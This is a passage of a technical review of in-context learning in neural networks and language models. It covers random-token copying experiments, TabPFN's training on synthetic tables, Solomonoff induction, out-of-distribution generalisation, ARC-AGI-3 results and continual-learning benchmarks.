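One remedy is to build tasks out of random tokens, since a long random string is almost certain to be absent from the training data. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, did this with Pythia, a family of ten open models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and with several models from Meta's Llama family. They gave each model 1,000 problems per task:

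- In the copying task, ten random tokens and a target token appear, followed by ten unrelated tokens. The first ten then appear again, and the model has to produce the target.
- In a harder version, different random tokens interrupt the string each time it appears.
- In the position task, every example shows four words and repeats the one in a certain place, such as the second. The model has to do the same with four new words.
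- In the detection task, the label depends on which of two target words occurs in a sequence, possibly among distracting words.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Pythia, 160 million weights | Pythia, 410 million | Pythia, 12 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 51.8 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Copying with ten interrupting tokens | 8.7 | 45.2 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
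| Position: first word | 21.4 | 61.9 | 77.8 | 87.8 |
| Position: second word | 2.8 | 12.8 | 22.4 | 40.0 |
| Position: third word | 2.4 | 23.3 | 29.7 | 33.8 |
| Position: fourth word | 16.2 | 62.6 | 90.1 | 99.1 |
| Detection, no distractors | 55.2 | 97.5 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Detection, ten distractors | 37.1 | 65.7 | 66.9 | 71.8 |

Memory can't explain the nearly perfect copying. The models must have acquired a procedure that works on strings they had never seen.

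The procedure is far from general, though. A short computer program could return the second of four words as easily as the first. The largest Pythia model usually found the first and last words, but it found each of the middle two only about as often as random guessing among the four would. With ten distractors, its accuracy on the two-label detection task fell from 99.4% to 66.9%.

The models also copied rare tokens less reliably than common ones. Most training datasets are too large to count every token, so Niu and colleagues used a token's number in the model's vocabulary as a rough measure of its rarity. The method that builds the vocabulary adds the most common character sequences first, so they get the lowest numbers. In the largest Pythia model, the correlation between token number and copying accuracy was −0.76.

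Checkpoints saved during training show that the 12-billion-parameter model learned to copy common tokens first. Its accuracy on rare tokens then began to catch up, but the gap between the two stabilised instead of closing. Longer training of the same kind is therefore unlikely to remove it.

These results contradict Olsson and colleagues' claim that models can complete a repeated pattern whatever its items are. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but is not an independent symbolic algorithm, which would treat all symbols alike. They add that memorisation can still contribute to performance on familiar benchmarks, so their findings are compatible with those of Golchin and colleagues.

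Errors on rare tokens could also arise because training left the activations for some rare tokens almost the same. An induction head may then confuse these tokens even though it applies the same procedure as it does to common ones. In that case, the models do have a copying algorithm, but it receives poor inputs. Researchers could test this by making the activations for rare tokens more distinct and checking whether copying improves. This would not explain the failures on the middle words of the position task, which used common words.

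### Learning rules for artificial languages

Niu and colleagues tested fairly simple patterns. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) used nine tasks from computer science, written in artificial symbols so that knowledge of ordinary language would help little.

The study starts from a formal definition based on probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard framework in learning theory. A learner f has learned a task if

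Pr[error(f) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

The learner's error rate on new inputs must be at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This condition doesn't specify how the learner stores what it has learned. De Wynter argues that in-context learning therefore qualifies in principle, since a model with a prompt maps examples and a query to a prediction. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model meets the condition.

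In the usual PAC framework, test inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. Wies and colleagues keep this assumption in their version for prompts. De Wynter also requires the learner to succeed on test inputs from a different distribution. For instance, a model that has seen examples of small mazes should also be able to judge large ones.

The experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, all released in 2023 or 2024. Each model made 1.89 million predictions, from prompts with up to 100 examples. De Wynter deliberately gave 5% of the items the wrong label, so a model that had learned the true rule could score at most about 95%. A higher score would suggest that the model had memorised answers.

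The table gives the language models' average result with whichever prompt produced the highest average. The last column gives the best result from three conventional methods: decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. Guessing gives 50% on every task except the last.

| Task | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
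| Check whether a path visits every point of a graph once | 89% | – |
| Check the final balance of a vending machine | 81% | 84% |
| Decide whether a string has an even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Check whether a set of moves connects two parts of a path in a maze | 77% | – |
| Check the result of adding and removing items from a stack | 73% | 72% |
| Check a route through a maze | 63% | – |
| Check whether one string is another reversed | 61% | 72% |
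| Calculate the final balance of a vending machine | 16% | – |

The comparison favours the conventional methods, which trained on 2,000 items. Even so, the language models' scores differ by 31 points between finding a pattern and checking a route. Computer scientists consider these tasks closely related because both require only a machine with a fixed, finite memory.

Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, and the best averages usually came with 50 to 100 examples. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy was very low at first, but with enough examples it came close to the results with proper instructions. The models were therefore getting much of what they needed from the examples. Kirsch and colleagues require only that a learner improve with more examples, so by their definition the models were learning.

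They did not meet the stricter definition. Accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the examples. Chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to write out intermediate steps, gave the best results on four tasks, but on average accuracy with them fell almost three times as steeply as with any other type of prompt. De Wynter concludes that the models rely on statistical regularities in the prompt more than on the relations that define the task, and that in-context learning is real but not robust.

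Some of this weakness may have other causes. De Wynter counted replies in the wrong format as errors, which explains why some prompts with two examples scored below 25% on yes-or-no questions. Excluding these replies made the special weakness of chain-of-thought prompts hard to see. The conventional methods also got worse under distribution shift on every task except counting zeros, even though they are learning algorithms. Failing the stricter definition therefore does not distinguish in-context learning from ordinary machine learning.

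The scores in the table are also weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 would do, because the tested models are older and don't include reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps by default. De Wynter predicts that reasoning models would score higher but would still be uneven across tasks and sensitive to shifts.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared learning from a prompt with further training on the same kind of task. The tasks used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. A model passed the test if it gave higher probabilities to strings in the language than to strings outside it. This avoids de Wynter's problem with badly formatted replies, because the model doesn't have to write an answer.

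Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning on strings from the same distribution as the examples, but that the two methods did equally well on strings from a different one. De Wynter attributes in-context learning's weakness under distribution shift to the temporary way a model encodes its prompt. If that were the main cause, fine-tuning should do better under such a shift, because it stores what it learns in the weights. The result from Ghosh and colleagues doesn't fit that expectation, though their tasks and measure of success differed from de Wynter's.

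In-context learning also varied much more between models than fine-tuning did, and it was sensitive to which tokens made up the language. Replacing a formal language's symbols doesn't change its rules, so a learner that had separated the rules from the symbols would do equally well with either set. Like the errors on rare tokens, this sensitivity suggests that what a language model can learn from a prompt depends on how familiar the symbols are from training.

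## How general is a learned learning algorithm?

A learner that depends on familiar symbols is less general than it could be, but no learner can be completely general. Suppose an unknown rule labels each of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 as 0 or 1, so there are eight possible rules. A learner is given the labels of 1 and 2 and has to predict the label of 3. Whatever those labels are, exactly two rules fit them, and these two rules give 3 opposite labels. If all eight rules are equally likely, every learner is right half the time, including one that ignores its examples.

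David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem extends this to any number of inputs. If all possible rules are weighted equally, every learner has the same average accuracy on inputs that its examples don't cover. But most of these rules have no pattern, while real tasks usually have one. The nearest-neighbour method works because similar inputs often have similar outputs, and it fails where they don't. A general-purpose learner is therefore one whose assumptions suit a wide and useful range of tasks.

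A trained network gets many of its assumptions from its training tasks. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) point out in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* that good performance on these tasks guarantees nothing about performance outside their range, which depends on the architecture, the optimiser and the loss function. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) asks how well a model learns genuinely new tasks, and how this depends on their relationship to the training tasks.

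Consider a network that has learned to fit straight lines with slopes between −1 and 1 from ten exact examples. It could face at least three kinds of novelty:

- A new task of a familiar kind, such as a line with a slope of 0.37 that never occurred in training. The Adaptive Agent's test tasks were of this kind.
- A new kind of task, such as fitting a wave. The transfer from handwritten digits to clothes was a step in this direction.
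- Longer or noisier data, such as a thousand examples of an ordinary line, or ten examples with errors in them.

A network can cope with one of these and fail at another.

### Learning real tables from synthetic ones

The strongest evidence of useful generality comes from TabPFN, a transformer that fills in a missing column of a table. Tables are a demanding test because the same number can be a drug dose in one and a temperature in another. For about 20 years, the best methods for tables were gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. These methods need to be trained afresh on each table. TabPFN reads the table as its context and predicts the missing values in a single pass, without changing its weights.

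Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it entirely on synthetic tables. A program makes each table as follows:

1. It chooses general properties, such as the number of rows and columns.
2. It draws a random causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects.
3. It gives the arrows random functions, such as small neural networks, decision trees or a step that turns numbers into categories.
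4. For each row, it puts random numbers into the graph's starting points and calculates the other values by following the arrows, adding noise along the way.
5. It selects some points in the graph as visible columns and another as the column to predict. It may then distort or round the values, or remove some of them.

In a very small graph, A and B could be random numbers, C could be the sine of A plus noise, and D could be 1 whenever B + C is positive. If the table shows only A, B and D, the network has to learn how D depends on A and B without seeing C. The next table comes from a different graph, so knowing this rule won't help with it.

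During training, the program hides the target column in some rows, and the network predicts it from the rest of the table. As with the coins, the network learns to approximate Bayes-optimal predictions for its training distribution. Training used about 100 million tables and took two weeks on eight graphics processors. In each layer, a cell attends first to the other cells in its row and then to the others in its column, which makes the predictions independent of the order of rows and columns.

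Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 input columns. The table compares it with CatBoost, a leading tree-based method. On each dataset, the best of all the methods compared scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Tuning is a search for good settings that lasts up to four hours.

| Type of prediction | TabPFN, default | CatBoost, default | TabPFN, tuned | CatBoost, tuned |
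|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 0.939 | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Numbers | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.968 | 0.875 |

TabPFN with default settings took 2.8 seconds on average to learn and predict categories, and it beat every individual method that had four hours of tuning. It matched CatBoost's default accuracy with half the training rows. CatBoost still won on some datasets and, once trained, was much faster at making a single prediction. On a table of 10,000 rows and ten columns, CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds and TabPFN took 0.2 seconds.

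This is strong evidence of task learning, because TabPFN's weights contain nothing from any real table. It is weaker evidence that TabPFN can handle unfamiliar kinds of table, because the researchers knew that real tables have missing values, irrelevant columns and rounded numbers, and they put all of these into the synthetic training tables.

### Where tabular models fall behind

Most tests of tabular models draw the rows to predict at random from the same data as the examples. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) assembled 142 datasets that include harder cases, such as grouped data, where a model might learn from patients in some hospitals and make predictions for patients in another. It tested three tabular foundation models, including an earlier TabPFN. On half of the datasets, at least one of these models beat all the conventional methods, and on another 20% at least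 one equalled the best conventional method.

The foundation models fell behind on many of the others. When the researchers analysed all the dataset properties together, only grouped data and having more than 100,000 training rows clearly worsened the models' ranking. They concluded that these models are "not yet fully general for tabular data". Some of the researchers work on TabPFN, so they had no obvious reason to make it look worse. In medicine, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues) found no overall advantage for the newer models.

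Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the newest version, which accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 input columns, compared with 1,000 rows and 100 columns for the first version. On TabArena, a benchmark of mostly standard tables, a variant that spends extra computation on each prediction came first out of 89 methods and won 96% of its comparisons with the best conventional method. TabPFN-3.5 also came first overall on the benchmark from *Beyond IID*. Carefully tuned neural networks did better on that benchmark's grouped, time-ordered and very large datasets, but when Prior Labs excluded tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best methods on grouped and time-ordered data.

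This version added synthetic tables in which the rows to predict belong to a different group from the examples. Its results on grouped data improved, as one would expect if TabPFN has to be trained on each kind of difficulty. However, the company also doubled the network's width and changed how it represents numbers, so the new tables may not be the reason. The comparison with conventional methods is also uneven, because on some grouped datasets only the TabPFN models received the column that identifies the group.

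### An ideal learner for every computable pattern

TabPFN's designers chose which kinds of table to generate. A more ambitious approach is to train on every pattern that a computer program could produce. The ideal predictor for this case is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It considers every program that could have generated the sequence so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts what comes next by combining the programs' outputs. It gives a string x the weight

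M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and the length is in bits. A 10-bit program starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit program. If both have produced the right output so far but disagree about the next symbol, the shorter one's prediction counts eight times as much. This is the mixture of tasks from the coin example, with programs as the tasks and a prior that favours simple ones.

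Suppose the sequence consists of 0s and 1s and comes from a program of N bits. The total weight of all programs is at most 1. The predictor always chooses the symbol with more weight, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. After k mistakes, at most 2^(−k) is left. The true program is never eliminated and has a weight of 2^(−N), so k can't exceed N. If a 100-bit program prints an endless sequence, the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes on it.

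The guarantee doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the predictor does not treat all sequences as equally likely. A typical random sequence has no program much shorter than itself, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful for most sequences.

No computer can carry out the full calculation. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without printing anything more. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs. Even after waiting a million steps for a program's next symbol, we can't always know whether it will ever appear.

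### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to predict, one symbol at a time, the output of random programs that were stopped early. They generated the programs in a simple language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They proved that a sufficiently powerful and well-trained network would approach Solomonoff induction as these limits and the amount of data grew.

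Larger networks made better predictions, and all of them beat a benchmark that the researchers had calculated from the programs that generated the data. The benchmark was loose because nobody can calculate the ideal predictor's score. In a separate experiment, the researchers got a clearer result by training networks on a family of random sources with a known optimal predictor. The largest transformer matched that predictor, and the largest LSTM came close.

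The networks trained on random programs transferred only modestly to other tasks. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the transformers did slightly better than random guessing. In the experiments with sources of known type, transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols also did not perform as well on sequences of 1,024, while LSTMs generalized better to the longer sequences.

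Useful programs can also be rare, even in a language that can express every program. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a random program could in principle produce a picture of a cow or the works of Shakespeare, but that training would almost certainly never include such a program. Text written by people contains far more of the patterns that people care about.

### Small average errors and rare tasks

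A real network only approximates the best predictor for its training distribution. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much harm this can do. Let w be the probability of a task in training, and let η be the number of bits by which the network's average loss per sequence exceeds the minimum. They proved that the network's total squared error over a sequence from that task is at most about

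1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

If a task makes up about one in a million training sequences (w = 2^(−20)), the bound is about 22 for a perfect predictor (η = 0). It rises to about 11,500 at η = 0.01, which would look like excellent training.

Errors of this size are possible. Suppose a predictor is perfect except after one opening, which occurs in one of a million training sequences. After that opening, it guesses at random for the next 10,000 symbols, each 0 or 1. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, so the average loss per sequence rises by at most 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits. Yet on a predictable task that always starts with this opening, the predictor makes 10,000 useless predictions.

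This is a worst case, and Li and Teng don't show that ordinary training produces such predictors. When tasks are as common as they were in training, the average additional error is only proportional to η. But the result weakens the argument that a network can handle every task that has some probability under its training distribution. If that probability is tiny, the training loss barely constrains what the network does on that task. Developers can reduce the problem by making important rare tasks more common in the training data.

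### Failures outside the training range

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz trained transformers to fit linear functions of ten numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then tested the transformers with the mean of every number shifted to 2 or 4, without changing how the outputs depended on the inputs.

With a mean of 2, the transformers degraded more gracefully than a simpler network that averages its summaries of the examples. With a mean of 4, neither kind of network learned from its context. In training, a single number reaches 4 about once in 30,000 draws, so ten such numbers together would practically never occur. Least squares would still have found the right coefficients from ten exact examples. The transformers had matched least squares on familiar inputs, but evidently used a procedure that worked over a narrower range of inputs. The network that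 did best on familiar inputs was not necessarily the best on shifted ones.

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) changed the rule instead. They first trained a transformer on two families of linear functions, one with 20 nonzero coefficients and the other with two. The transformer identified the family from the examples in its context and did almost as well as a transformer trained on that family alone.

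In another experiment, the families were straight lines and sine waves. The transformer fitted both well, but its predictions for a weighted sum of the two were reasonable only when the line or the wave dominated, and became erratic when both contributed substantially. It also did badly on waves with frequencies so high or so low that they had almost never appeared in training.

The Bayesian account helps explain the erratic predictions. The training examples contained no noise, so once the context rules out every line and every sine wave, every task in the prior has zero posterior probability. Bayes' rule then gives no prediction, and nothing in training determines what the network should predict. With noisy training data, the closest line or wave would at least have been a sensible choice.

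In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that transformers given an unfamiliar function behaved as if they were fitting a function from the training family to the examples. The models also learned meaningless labels only when nothing else about the task had changed, so success in tests that use such labels may not show that a model can learn a new task.

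### Training on part of the task space

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from leaving a region of tasks out of training instead of a whole family. Each task was a linear function with ten coefficients whose squares added up to one, so the possible tasks formed the surface of a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The researchers trained each transformer only on tasks within a certain angle of one chosen point, then tested it on the whole sphere.

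Transformers trained only on tasks within an angle of the pole well below 120° did well on tasks in that range and worse on tasks outside it. When the training range reached about 120° or more, they did well on tasks at every angle, even those almost directly opposite the pole. With noisy examples, this threshold was about 135°.

The threshold was near 120° with both three and ten coefficients, and changing the depth of the transformer didn't move it much. The region within 120° of the pole contains about 94% of all tasks with ten coefficients but only 75% with three, so the small share of tasks missing with ten doesn't seem to explain the result. When training covers this region, a task directly opposite the pole is still 60° from the nearest training task.

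These transformers did better on the excluded tasks than the Bayes-optimal predictor for their training distribution. That predictor can at best choose the nearest tasks inside the training region. As in Raventós and colleagues' experiments, the transformers generalised because training had not reached the Bayesian optimum. Even those trained only on tasks within 45° of the pole, a region with less than 1% of all tasks, had some success outside it.

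With few examples, transformers trained on a small region were more accurate within it than least squares, because they could rule out most coefficients in advance. Transformers that worked on the whole sphere performed about as well as least squares.

The transformers again memorised the training tasks when there were very few of them. When trained on many tasks from a small region, they learned new tasks only within that region. They learned new tasks across the whole sphere only when the training tasks were both numerous and varied, so the number of tasks alone does not measure the diversity of training data.

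Goddard and colleagues suggest that Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's transformers failed because their training inputs were too similar. In Goddard and colleagues' own tests, more varied inputs helped, but not consistently. They also cite Hill and colleagues, whose transformers failed on coefficient lists at right angles to all those in training. The outcomes may differ because even a small region around a pole includes tasks that vary slightly in every direction. Training there covers all ten coefficients to some extent, whereas Hill and colleagues tested directions that their training tasks had never used.

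### How often extreme tasks appear

Developers can also include the whole range of tasks and choose how common the extreme ones are. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) compares normal distributions with heavy-tailed ones, in which extreme values are more common. A value more than five standard deviations from the mean occurs about once in 1.7 million draws from a normal distribution, but about once in 300 draws from the heaviest-tailed distribution the paper tested.

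They proved that a Bayes-optimal predictor's error in identifying a task θ after T observations has an upper limit whose main term is proportional to

log(1/π(θ)) / T

where π(θ) is the density of the training distribution at that task. Twice as many observations halve this term. For tasks far from the centre, log(1/π(θ)) grows with the square of the distance under a normal distribution but only with its logarithm under a heavy-tailed one. At a distance of 10, ignoring constants, that is 100 compared with about 9.

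However, a network needs more training tasks to learn a heavy-tailed distribution properly, because the extreme tasks differ so much from each other. In regression experiments with unlimited training tasks, transformers trained on normal distributions did best on test tasks close to the centre, and those trained on heavy-tailed distributions did best on distant ones. When training included only a few tasks, the heavy-tailed distributions lost their advantage.

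Azizian and Hasan also predicted that networks need more training tasks when each observation depends strongly on earlier ones. In a test, reducing the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for strongly dependent sequences but barely changed it for weakly dependent ones.

### Generality or a larger set of familiar tasks

These results fit two views of how a wider range of training tasks helps. On the narrow view, a network does well on a new task only if it has trained on similar ones, and more variety helps because more new tasks will resemble a training task. On the broad view, enough variety leads the network to learn a procedure that also works on tasks unlike any in training.

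The narrow view fits the failure on sums of lines and waves, and perhaps TabPFN's progress on grouped data. Goddard and colleagues' results are the best evidence for the broad view, because nearness to the training tasks can't explain equal success on the far side of the sphere. But their tasks are unusual in that least squares solves all of them equally well, so a network that learns it for most of the sphere can use it unchanged on the rest. Training on lines and waves separately doesn't require a network to learn any procedure that would also fit their sum.

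A better test would add variety far from the test task. Researchers could choose ten families of functions, such as lines, waves, steps and parabolas, and train networks on sums of two families. They would always leave out lines plus waves. Some networks would see sums from five pairs of families, and others would see sums from all 44 remaining pairs. The number of training sequences and the frequency of lines and waves would be the same for every network. If the error on lines plus waves fell steadily as the other pairs became more varied, the networks would have learned to combine functions in general, as the broad view predicts. If the error fell only once that sum was added to the training data, the narrow view would be right.

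The same design would work for TabPFN. Researchers could train three identical networks, one on the usual synthetic tables, one on those plus grouped tables, and one on those plus an equal number of unusual tables that aren't grouped. If the third network did better than the first on real grouped data, that would be evidence of generality. An improvement only in the second would mean that the designers had just made one more kind of table familiar.

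## What does learning to learn add as a capability, and what does it lack?

Comparing networks in this way requires a measure of learning, and a single accuracy score is a poor one. Suppose model A labels 70% of items correctly before seeing any examples and 72% after 50, while model B goes from 20% to 80%. If both improve steadily, A averages 71% and B averages 50%, so A is far ahead on a benchmark that reports the average. B is eight points ahead on a benchmark that tests only after 50 examples. Neither score shows that B got most of its ability from the examples and A got almost none. A is still the better choice for short tasks, because B overtakes it only at the 44th example.

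Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate learning from prior ability by running every system twice on the same series of problems. In one run the system keeps its experience from problem to problem, and in the other they reset it before each problem. They then calculate

gain = (r_kept − r_reset) / (r_max − r_reset)

where r is the average score in each run and r_max is the highest possible score. Model A's gain is (71 − 70) / (100 − 70), or about 3%, and model B's is (50 − 20) / (100 − 20), or about 38%. The subtraction removes what each model could do without experience, and the division allows for A having less room to improve.

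### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. On this view, skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise that skill to any level by building in knowledge or adding training data. A fair comparison of systems has to control for their priors (what they knew beforehand), their experience, and how much the new tasks differ from earlier ones.

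Chollet also limits the definition to a chosen range of tasks, since the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that is good at everything. People, for example, are good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

To make priors equal, Chollet proposed tests that assume only what people are thought to know from birth: that objects persist and agents pursue goals, plus the basics of number and geometry. The tests exclude language and learned symbols such as arrows.

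The main objection is that prior knowledge is hard to control for. Chollet doesn't want to control for innate learning strategies, because they are the intelligence that the test should measure, but he concedes in a footnote that the line between these strategies and knowledge is subjective. For example, the brain's mechanisms for navigating a flat surface could count as either.

Trained networks make this problem worse. TabPFN learns a new table in seconds, after training on about 100 million synthetic ones. It is a very efficient learner if those tables count as priors, but a very inefficient one compared with a decision tree if they count as experience, because the tree needs only the new table. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's paper, doubts that intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. The gain formula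 avoids part of the difficulty because both runs use the same weights. It still favours a model whose training included similar problems, since that model has already learned which patterns to look for.

### Games without instructions

Chollet's definition led to the ARC-AGI tests. The first two versions consist of visual puzzles on coloured grids, while ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses games. At each step the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions an agent needs on each level with the number people needed when they first played it. To score 100%, an agent must finish every level in no more actions than this human baseline.

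People can solve all the games. The table shows how quickly AI systems caught up in 2026. The figures for March and July come from Zeng and colleagues, those for September from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for December from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Month | Model | Standard setup | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
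| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, as ARC Prize described it in September, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other setup, the provider's software keeps the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

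The difference is largest when the model reasons least. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% in the standard setup and 98.4% with its earlier reasoning kept. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. Reasoning longer therefore partly compensated for losing earlier work, but added almost nothing when that work was kept. The model could work out the games, but the standard setup discarded much of what it had worked out.

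This is strong evidence of learning within a sequence, because the agent has to discover each game's rules by playing. ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the test counts only actions, not the experience that went into training or the computation, which cost about $19,000 for the 99.9% result. Chollet's 2019 paper advises against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than people have at birth, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about games. The scores show that a system with vast prior knowledge can learn a new game in few actions, but they don't show that it learns as efficiently as a person who starts with less.

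The older puzzles are nearly solved too. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-2 with a score of 91.25%, while the previous year's winner scored 24.03%. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Learning from new material

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn from documents, as people often do at work. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing material that models were unlikely to have seen in training, such as the laws and court cases of an invented country, and set 1,899 tasks on them. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In a control without the contexts, the solving rate was below 1%, so recall can't explain the successes. The models did worst, at 11.8%, on tasks that required inferring a law from data or working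 within a simulated environment.

These figures probably understate the models' understanding. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria, of which there are 16.6 on average (Epoch AI, *CL-bench*). A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would solve about 17% of such tasks. The models are also older than those in the ARC-AGI-3 table. Better ways of handling the material may not help much, though. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods on the same benchmark and found limited gains over putting the whole context in the prompt.

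Continual Learning Bench tests learning from experience. In one of its six tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with odd conventions, such as prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. It can run up to 15 queries per question to explore the database, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. A system that remembers the conventions needs fewer queries over time. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

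The table gives average results over the six tasks. On the reward scale, 0% is the result for GPT-5.4 without memory and 100% is the best possible result.

| Model | Memory | Reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 22.3% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Own notes | 3.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Full context | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | 15.1% | 20.2% |
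| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full context | −5.6% | 6.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro learned something from its experience, even though it still did worse than GPT-5.4 did with no experience. The reward alone would not have shown this learning.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full context works better than dedicated memory systems such as Mem0. Full context does earn higher rewards, but its advantage in gain is less clear. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and full context have equal gains, and both figures are uncertain by six points or more. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard from November 2026, Mem0 leads full context by 22.4% to 18.9%. The leaderboard still includes only models from spring 2026 or earlier, and a human baseline is in preparation.

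The models often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback exposed them. GPT-5.4 with full context also gained almost nothing on the first problem after a task changed, which suggests that it carried little over from the earlier stages. A model therefore does not always reuse information that is in its context.

### What disappears with the context

An in-context learner loses what it has learned when a session ends. A model that has worked out a database's conventions over 40 questions has to work them out again in the next session, unless something saves them. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn, Zhong and Mirrokni compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones. Such a model has only the knowledge stored in its weights during training and whatever is in its current context.

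The state also limits how much a model can learn in one session. A recurrent network's state is fixed in size. A transformer has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so each attention head makes about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a text of a million.

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems need continual learning, in which a system retains what it learns while in use. Behrouz and his co-authors argue that they do, because current models can't acquire new abilities beyond the immediate context, and existing remedies require a lot of computation, depend on external components, generalise poorly, or cause the model to forget older knowledge. They propose designing models without a sharp division between training and use.

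Other researchers have greatly improved results by changing only what a model carries forward. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the rise in GPT-5.6's scores to keeping its reasoning and condensing long histories, and argues that agents do best when they remember what they have done. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the record of past moves, and use it to plan. With unchanged weights, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached about 99% on the public games. They replayed low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those in the ARC-AGI-3 table.

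These results show that a context can support a lot of learning, but only over the length of a game. Continual Learning Bench is also short, with 12 to 120 problems per task. Neither tests whether notes and long contexts would be enough for an assistant that works in the same company for a year.

Whether training works better than a written record depends largely on how easily the thing learned can be written down. A note can record that prices are in cents, and a program can record the rules of a game. It's harder to write down how to recognise a subtle fault in a machine after seeing 10,000 recordings of it, so training on the recordings might work better. But a person can read, correct and delete written notes, whereas a change to the weights may affect unrelated abilities.

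A convincing test would have to distinguish learning from looking things up. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many benchmarks supply a finished history and test the system with questions about it, which measures access to the history and usually can't show that the system formed a new ability. The evidence is better when feedback during the test improves later behaviour compared with a matched run without feedback. To settle the debate, researchers could give two copies of a model the same months of work and feedback, letting one keep only notes and context while the other also updates its weights. They could then compare the two on new problems of the same kind.

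### Memory written while the model reads

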